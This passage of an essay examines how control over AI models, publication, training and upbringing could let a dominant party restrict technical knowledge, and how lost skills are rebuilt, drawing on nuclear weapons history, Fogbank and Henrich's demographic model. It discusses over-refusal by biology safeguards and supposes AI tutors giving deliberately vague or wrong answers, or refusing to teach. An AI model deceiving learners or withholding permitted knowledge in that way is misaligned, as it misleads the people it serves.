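AGMAI, a group of mathematicians who advise on such releases, objects to this arrangement. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by AGMAI, asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, and Constantin quotes the group's warning of a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. In Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026), Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, says he fears that the knowledge itself will end up behind paywalls, and that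 people could then understand new research only by paying for a chatbot.

A company may publish a result that nobody understands. AGMAI has separate rules for papers that no human yet understands, and wants the companies to pay for the work needed to understand them. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results had a formal version, which a computer can check line by line, but a formal version may not help a reader much. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the formal version of an earlier OpenAI proof and the paper published with it, so the computer had checked a different argument from the one mathematicians were reading.

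On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, a set of equations used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists. By 10 November the physicists had published about a million lines of formal code but not the readable proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They released everything on 25 November.

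In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that they held the material back to check that it was correct and credited others properly. Checking was reasonable, since the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to support its claim. But they also concluded that a group should not set the delay policy it applies. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, complains in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that for a month nobody outside could challenge what OpenAI had announced.

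Other people could in principle rediscover a withheld proof. This proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. But there was only one, and there will be fewer people like him if mathematicians leave such problems to machines.

### What AI tutors will answer

A student who can't get into a laboratory can still ask an AI about biology, unless its developer has blocked the answer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with new ones. iXBT reports that the safeguards cover questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design that could serve either medicine or weapons, and that Opus 5 answers those questions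 instead. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic also says it has blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development.

Restrictions mostly affect harmless learners, because they vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose people ask ten million questions about biology, and ten of them come from someone planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest also blocks about 100,000 harmless questions. These numbers are invented, but real filters also block harmless questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. The same cut in the example would leave about 15,000 harmless questions blocked.

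These limits apply to a few dangerous subjects and acts, and OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened some of them and let people apply for exceptions. OpenAI is also giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. None of the limits is evidence that either company wants to keep people ignorant. But a ruler with other aims could use the same technology, because a developer who can train a filter to recognise virology can also train one to recognise water treatment.

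For now, a student can turn to a textbook, a teacher or another model when an AI refuses to answer her question. She also knows from the refusal that there is something to look for. A ruler who wanted to hide that could have AI tutors give vague or slightly wrong answers instead. Experts would notice, but a child who had learned everything from such a tutor would have nothing to compare its answers with.

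### Training places and licences

A dominant party could let everyone read technical books and still keep people from doing the work, as the apartheid government kept trained African builders from practising their trade in white urban areas. This kind of restriction is easier when there are few workplaces to control. If a town has only one water plant, for example, the owner can keep people from working there by locking the door.

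Societies license doctors, pilots and reactor operators for good reasons, and AI companies now do something similar. Organisations whose legitimate research is affected by Opus 5.5's biological safeguards can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*. Such schemes favour people who already belong to a recognised institution, and they can exclude whole countries. OpenAI and Anthropic each pledged $5 million to give some mathematicians access to their models, but Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London told The Observer, as cited by Infobae, that no institution in her native Romania can apply.

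Controls on training leak when one skilled person gets away. From 1718 to 1824 Britain forbade skilled craftsmen to emigrate, partly to keep its industrial methods at home. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789, having memorized the designs. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought spinning machines but lacked the know-how to make them work properly. Slater built him machines that worked.

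Such a leak starts slowly. If one operator escaped and everyone with the skill trained two people every five years, there would be 27 operators after 15 years, more than the dozen or so the town needs. The skill can't leak this way once the last operator has died.

### What people are brought up to want

Children choose what to learn partly from what they see adults do. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patents to tax records and followed children whose families moved. Those who moved while young to places with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, usually in the fields common there. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if women around them did. Families who move to such places may differ in other ways, such as ambition, but ambition alone seems unlikely to lead a child to the particular technology her neighbours worked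 on.

A dominant party could therefore reduce children's interest in technical work just by keeping them from seeing the people who do it. It would not have to stop anyone from doing the work, and it would spend almost nothing if AI companions and tutors already looked after children. Nobody could easily distinguish this from an unplanned decline in interest, because in both cases children grow up with other interests.

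Upbringing is also the least complete of these controls. If it put 99.9% of the town's 40,000 residents off technical work, 40 would still be interested. That is more than the plant needs, unless they all prefer other technical work, such as working on radios.

### What widens access

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken a developer's control over tools and answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that these models were only a few months behind the best closed ones. A developer can't recall a model after people have copied it, and users can often train away its refusals. Infobae reports that Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal, told The Observer that open models are no substitute because they can't compete with the most advanced ones. He and Epoch could both be right, because a lag of a few months matters in a race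 to prove new theorems but matters less for established knowledge, such as the chemistry of coagulants, which has been in textbooks for decades.

AI can also teach more people, as long as it makes them think. Pupils in the Turkish school experiment learned less with an ordinary chatbot, but other trials have found gains. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a well-taught class. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time. The tutor worked from solutions the instructors had written, and the tests came right after each lesson, so the gains may not carry over to weaker material or last.

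In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used AI to help human tutors instead. In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, the AI suggested questions and hints that an experienced teacher might use. Pupils whose tutors had the AI were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of low-rated tutors. The AI cost about $20 per tutor a year. At that price, a town could afford to teach everyone the theory of water treatment, though neither trial taught anyone a trade.

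### Controls that could last for decades

Morland learned about the bomb from people who had worked on it, from documents and from published physics. If research moved inside closed AI systems, no employee would know the findings and no library could put a secret report on its open shelves by mistake. Outsiders could still rediscover the findings, since the same experiment gives the same result whoever runs it, but they would need enough skill and good enough tools.

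| What the dominant party controls | Main leak now | If research were closed | Could the control hold for decades? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and tools | Rival developers and copied models | Rivals would fall further behind | Yes, if one party also controlled chip making |
| Publication | Talkative staff, mistakes, rediscovery | Only theft and rediscovery would remain | Yes, for results that outsiders can't reach alone |
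| Tutors' answers | Books, teachers, other models | New subjects would have no books or human teachers | Only in new subjects |
| Training and licences | A practitioner who leaves or teaches in secret | There might be no practitioners | Yes, once the last one was gone |
| Upbringing | People who are curious anyway | They would have few adults to copy | For most people, but not for everyone |

It would not always matter if open models fell behind. Suppose closed research halved the speed at which they improved. After twenty years they would be about ten years behind, but they would still be far better than today's and could teach anything people know now. This assumes that somebody could still train them. A dominant party that controlled chip making could prevent that, leaving people with old models on ageing hardware.

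People could also learn by studying what the closed systems produced. A chemist can analyse a new coagulant, and an engineer can take a pump apart. They need instruments and training to do this, so a dominant party that also controlled access to those would leak much less knowledge than one that relied on secrecy alone.

Existing knowledge would be very hard to suppress, because millions of people have copies of it, but making it useless would be easier. The owner of the town's plant could replace its pumps, chemicals and software with ones designed inside a closed system. Anyone could still read the old manual on the server, but it would no longer match the plant.

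## Whether lost knowledge can be rebuilt or kept alive

To take back their water plant, the town's residents would have to learn to run it without a living operator to teach them. If the owner had replaced the equipment, they would also have no manual that matched it. The longer relearning took, the more power the owner would have over them, because twenty years of it would be a far greater burden than one.

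Suppose that if the town broke with the owner, it would have to truck in water at $30 million a year until its own people learned to run a plant. If learning took one year, leaving would cost $30 million, so over thirty years, ignoring interest, the owner could charge the town up to $1 million extra a year before leaving became cheaper. If learning took twenty years, the owner could charge up to $20 million extra a year. The residents could avoid most of the cost of leaving by learning while the plant still supplied them, but only if the owner didn't cut them off.

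### Copying the atomic bomb

Several countries built atomic bombs after the United States did, some of them with detailed plans. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue from this history that people could partly uninvent the bomb. The physics would survive in textbooks, but if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later builders would have to repeat much of the original invention. In a version of the study published in his book *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie suggests that a gap of about two generations might be enough.

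Even the first builders of the atomic bomb underestimated the practical work. The original plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, many of whom were solving engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

The Soviet Union set out to copy the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had helped design it, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a detailed description. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people. Officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Fuchs's information gave the team confidence in the design, but according to Khariton they still "had to do all the same calculations and experiments".

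Besides papers, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. The explosive blocks meant to compress the plutonium shrank unevenly as they set, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They also changed the design of the core twice.

| Country | Work began | First atomic test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
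|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description, but no experienced people |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | People who had worked on the American bomb |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known attempt to copy a design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but no full design |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of missing know-how, because every country also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, a huge industrial job, and some had less money or felt less urgency. MacKenzie concedes this, and also that some of the missing knowledge may have been in books on metallurgy or engineering. The first foreign tests also all seem to have worked, which would be surprising if the skill were extremely hard to acquire. Pakistan's case bears more directly on design. American officials said China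 had given Pakistan a proven design, yet Pakistan reportedly took several years to master the implosion system.

Iraq tried to make up for its lack of expertise in nuclear weapons by buying furnaces, presses and computer programs from abroad, but it had too few skilled people and still had no bomb by 1991. The shortage of skill was not the only cause, because Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

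These later builders knew the thing could be done, an advantage the town would share. The Soviet team could concentrate on plutonium first because the Americans had shown that it worked. The team could also get help from related trades, and when production problems overwhelmed Khariton's physicists, the government sent them an experienced mechanical engineer. The town could likewise ask a brewery's chemist to help with its water, unless machines had taken over the brewery too. Lee's guess that restarting the chip factories without their staff might take decades depends on everyone else keeping their skills. If they didn't, it could take much longer.

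Someone could deliberately make a loss of knowledge last. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with breaking up the materials and institutions that support the weapons. A dominant party could use the same method to make it hard for people to relearn how to run waterworks.

### Fogbank

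The United States later lost some of its own weapons knowledge. Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead that submarines carry. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, decided to refurbish the W76, it needed more Fogbank but could no longer make it. Edwards (2009), in *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles*, reports that files had gone missing and key staff had left.

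GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, put the cost of solving the production problems at $69 million. NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year later than planned. It had recognised the danger in advance and planned to build a new factory early, practise in an existing pilot plant and look into a substitute material. But it opened the factory about a year late, didn't use the pilot plant as planned and left the substitute until late in the programme.

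The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation therefore blames bad management rather than a lack of expertise. Both probably contributed, since better managers would have recovered the knowledge sooner but would still have had to recover it.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites a Los Alamos article that explains what had gone wrong. The original Fogbank depended on an impurity in one of its ingredients, and modern purification removed it. The original workers apparently didn't know that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written it down or taught it to an apprentice. Chemists had to find it by comparing the new material with the old.

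NNSA has made Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The recovery took years rather than generations, but the agency had money, laboratories, old samples and many chemists.

### How many people a skill needs

A skill can also decline while people still practise it, if too few do. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, models a group in which every learner copies the most skilled person. Most learners end up less skilled than that person, but a few become more skilled through luck or experiment. In a large group, the best learner will probably surpass the old master, and the next generation will copy that learner. In a small group, even the best learner may fall short, so each generation may learn from someone less skilled than the last generation did.

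Change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the person copied, β is how much learners' results vary, and N is the number of learners. (The 0.577 comes from the bell-like curve Henrich assumes for those results, which has a long tail of unusually good ones.) Variation helps because it produces the occasional learner who does better than the master. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest group that can keep the skill:

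Minimum N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

| Difficulty of copying (α/β) | Learners needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 11 |
| 5 | About 80 |
| 7 | About 600 |
| 9 | About 4,500 |

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 items in their toolkit, while people across the strait had hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools at older Tasmanian sites but none from roughly the last 3,500 years. But stone tools improved slightly. Henrich estimates that the island had 800 to 1,000 learners, enough in his model to improve simple skills but too few to keep the hardest ones. He assumes that Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else.

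Other researchers think Tasmanians had good reasons to give some things up. Seals and seabirds fed them well, so they may not have needed to fish. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar climate, went on using nets, bows and sewn clothing. Researchers also dispute whether Tasmanians ever fished much, because the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals they butchered.

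Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies and how selectively people learn. The second assumption greatly affects the population threshold. Henrich finds that the threshold stays the same if some learners copy their parents instead of the best person, but his equation works only if children copy their parents without any loss. If half the learners copied their parents and lost as much as everyone else, the minimum population for a difficulty of 7 would rise from about 600 to roughly 380,000. Much smaller populations have kept complicated skills, so either people learn very selectively or something other than population size keeps the skills alive.

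Some experimental evidence supports the idea that larger groups keep difficult skills better. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people learn to design an arrowhead and a fishing net in a computer game, and the larger groups kept the knowledge better. Estimates of exactly how large a group must be to keep a skill are much less reliable.

By Henrich's formula, a dozen water operators could maintain a skill only if its difficulty was below about 3.1. But they would have help that his model leaves out. They could read a manual, test the water and see whether a dose had worked, all of which would reduce the loss in copying. They could also learn from operators in other towns.

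*Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* points out that a small group can also lose a skill by chance. Suppose each expert in a town has a 30% chance of leaving before training a successor. The town has a 9% chance of losing the skill if it has two experts, and about a 0.2% chance if it has five.

People sometimes recover skills that a small group has lost. Henrich cites a 1912 report by the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers that the Banks Islanders in the Pacific had for a time lost the skill of making canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century, people on the largest island were gradually relearning it, but their canoes were cruder than the old ones and couldn't carry them beyond the nearby islands.

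### Keeping skills in use

Practice is the most direct way to keep a skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration required airlines to give pilots more training in flying by hand, including what to do when airspeed readings fail. It estimated that the rule, which also covered other training, would cost $274 million to $354 million.

There is some evidence that such practice matters. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots land by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the skill of flying by hand fades more than Casner and colleagues found. Pilots also have to practice the thinking involved, since those in Casner's study mostly made mistakes in working out where they were.

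The same approach would have few drawbacks at a waterworks. An operator could set the dose herself one day a week while the AI checked it for safety. Capping the accuracy of AI advice would also make people practise, but they would get worse advice every day.

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have replaced it. The Navy later worried that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites, and the academy resumed teaching the subject in 2015. It could do this easily because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped. The new course took only about three hours, which is enough to learn the principle but not to become good with a sextant. The Navy's experience is therefore better evidence for having a second institution that keeps teaching a skill than for the value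 of a very short course.

Archives are cheap too, but they preserve only what somebody recorded. In 2013 NASA engineers studied the F-1, the engine that launched the Apollo Moon rockets. They had the old drawings, but workers in the 1960s had built each engine partly by hand and adjusted it in ways the drawings didn't show. The engineers took a surviving engine apart, scanned the pieces and successfully fired one of its main components. They learned a lot from the engine itself, so an archive of machines and samples may be more useful than one of documents.

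A government can also pay experts to stay available when there is little for them to do. Britain let much of its submarine workforce go in the 1990s. The first boat of the next class, HMS Astute, was about four years late, and its builders needed help from American engineers. Lost skill was only one cause of the delay, along with a poor contract and trouble with new design software. The research organisation RAND later advised the US Navy to avoid a similar gap by starting its next design early or paying for more designers than it currently needed.

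Even paid experts need real work to keep their skills. The United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, estimated in 1995 that the country had at most a few dozen fully experienced weapons designers, and the number was falling. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist, describes how the laboratories tried to train successors to maintain weapons they could not test. The successors could learn from simulations and old test data, but no one could check their judgement with a new test.

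The town could keep twelve operators on call at $80,000 a year each, which comes to $24 per resident. If that cut the time needed to take over the plant from twenty years to one, the most the owner could charge in the earlier example would fall from $20 million a year to $1 million. But the operators would need somewhere to practise. If the owner kept them out of the plant, the town would have to build a small one. That would cost more, but it would also give the town a little water that the owner didn't control.

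### AI as the teacher

An AI with information about the plant could make recovery much faster. A Soviet engineer couldn't put questions to Fuchs's papers, but learners could ask an AI why a dose had failed. It could also simulate a hundred storms in a week and warn them away from methods that don't work. Such an AI could have told the British team how to make the crucible. Learners would still need practice with real equipment, and the AI might lack information about something like the Fogbank impurity if nobody had ever noticed it.

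An AI that taught every generation would also stop losses from building up. In Henrich's model, if twelve operators had a skill with α = 7 and β = 1, average skill would fall by about 3.9 in every generation. If each generation instead learned from an AI as good as today's best operator, and learned no better from it than from a person, the average would fall by 3.9 once and then stay level.

People can relearn skills from an AI only if they have access to it and it is willing to teach them. If a disaster destroyed the servers, the town could lose both the water plant and the AI that could teach residents to run it. An owner who had quadrupled the price of water would probably not let the AI train residents to manage without it. The AI could refuse to teach them, or teach them slightly wrong methods.

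The town could still learn ordinary water chemistry from an open-weight model on its own computers, but it could learn little about equipment designed after the model was trained. A competing AI company might also help, if one existed.

An AI teacher would therefore be most useful against drift and neglect, where people could start learning again at any time. The town's best protection against restriction would be to have the AI train a dozen operators while it would still teach them, and make sure they kept practising.
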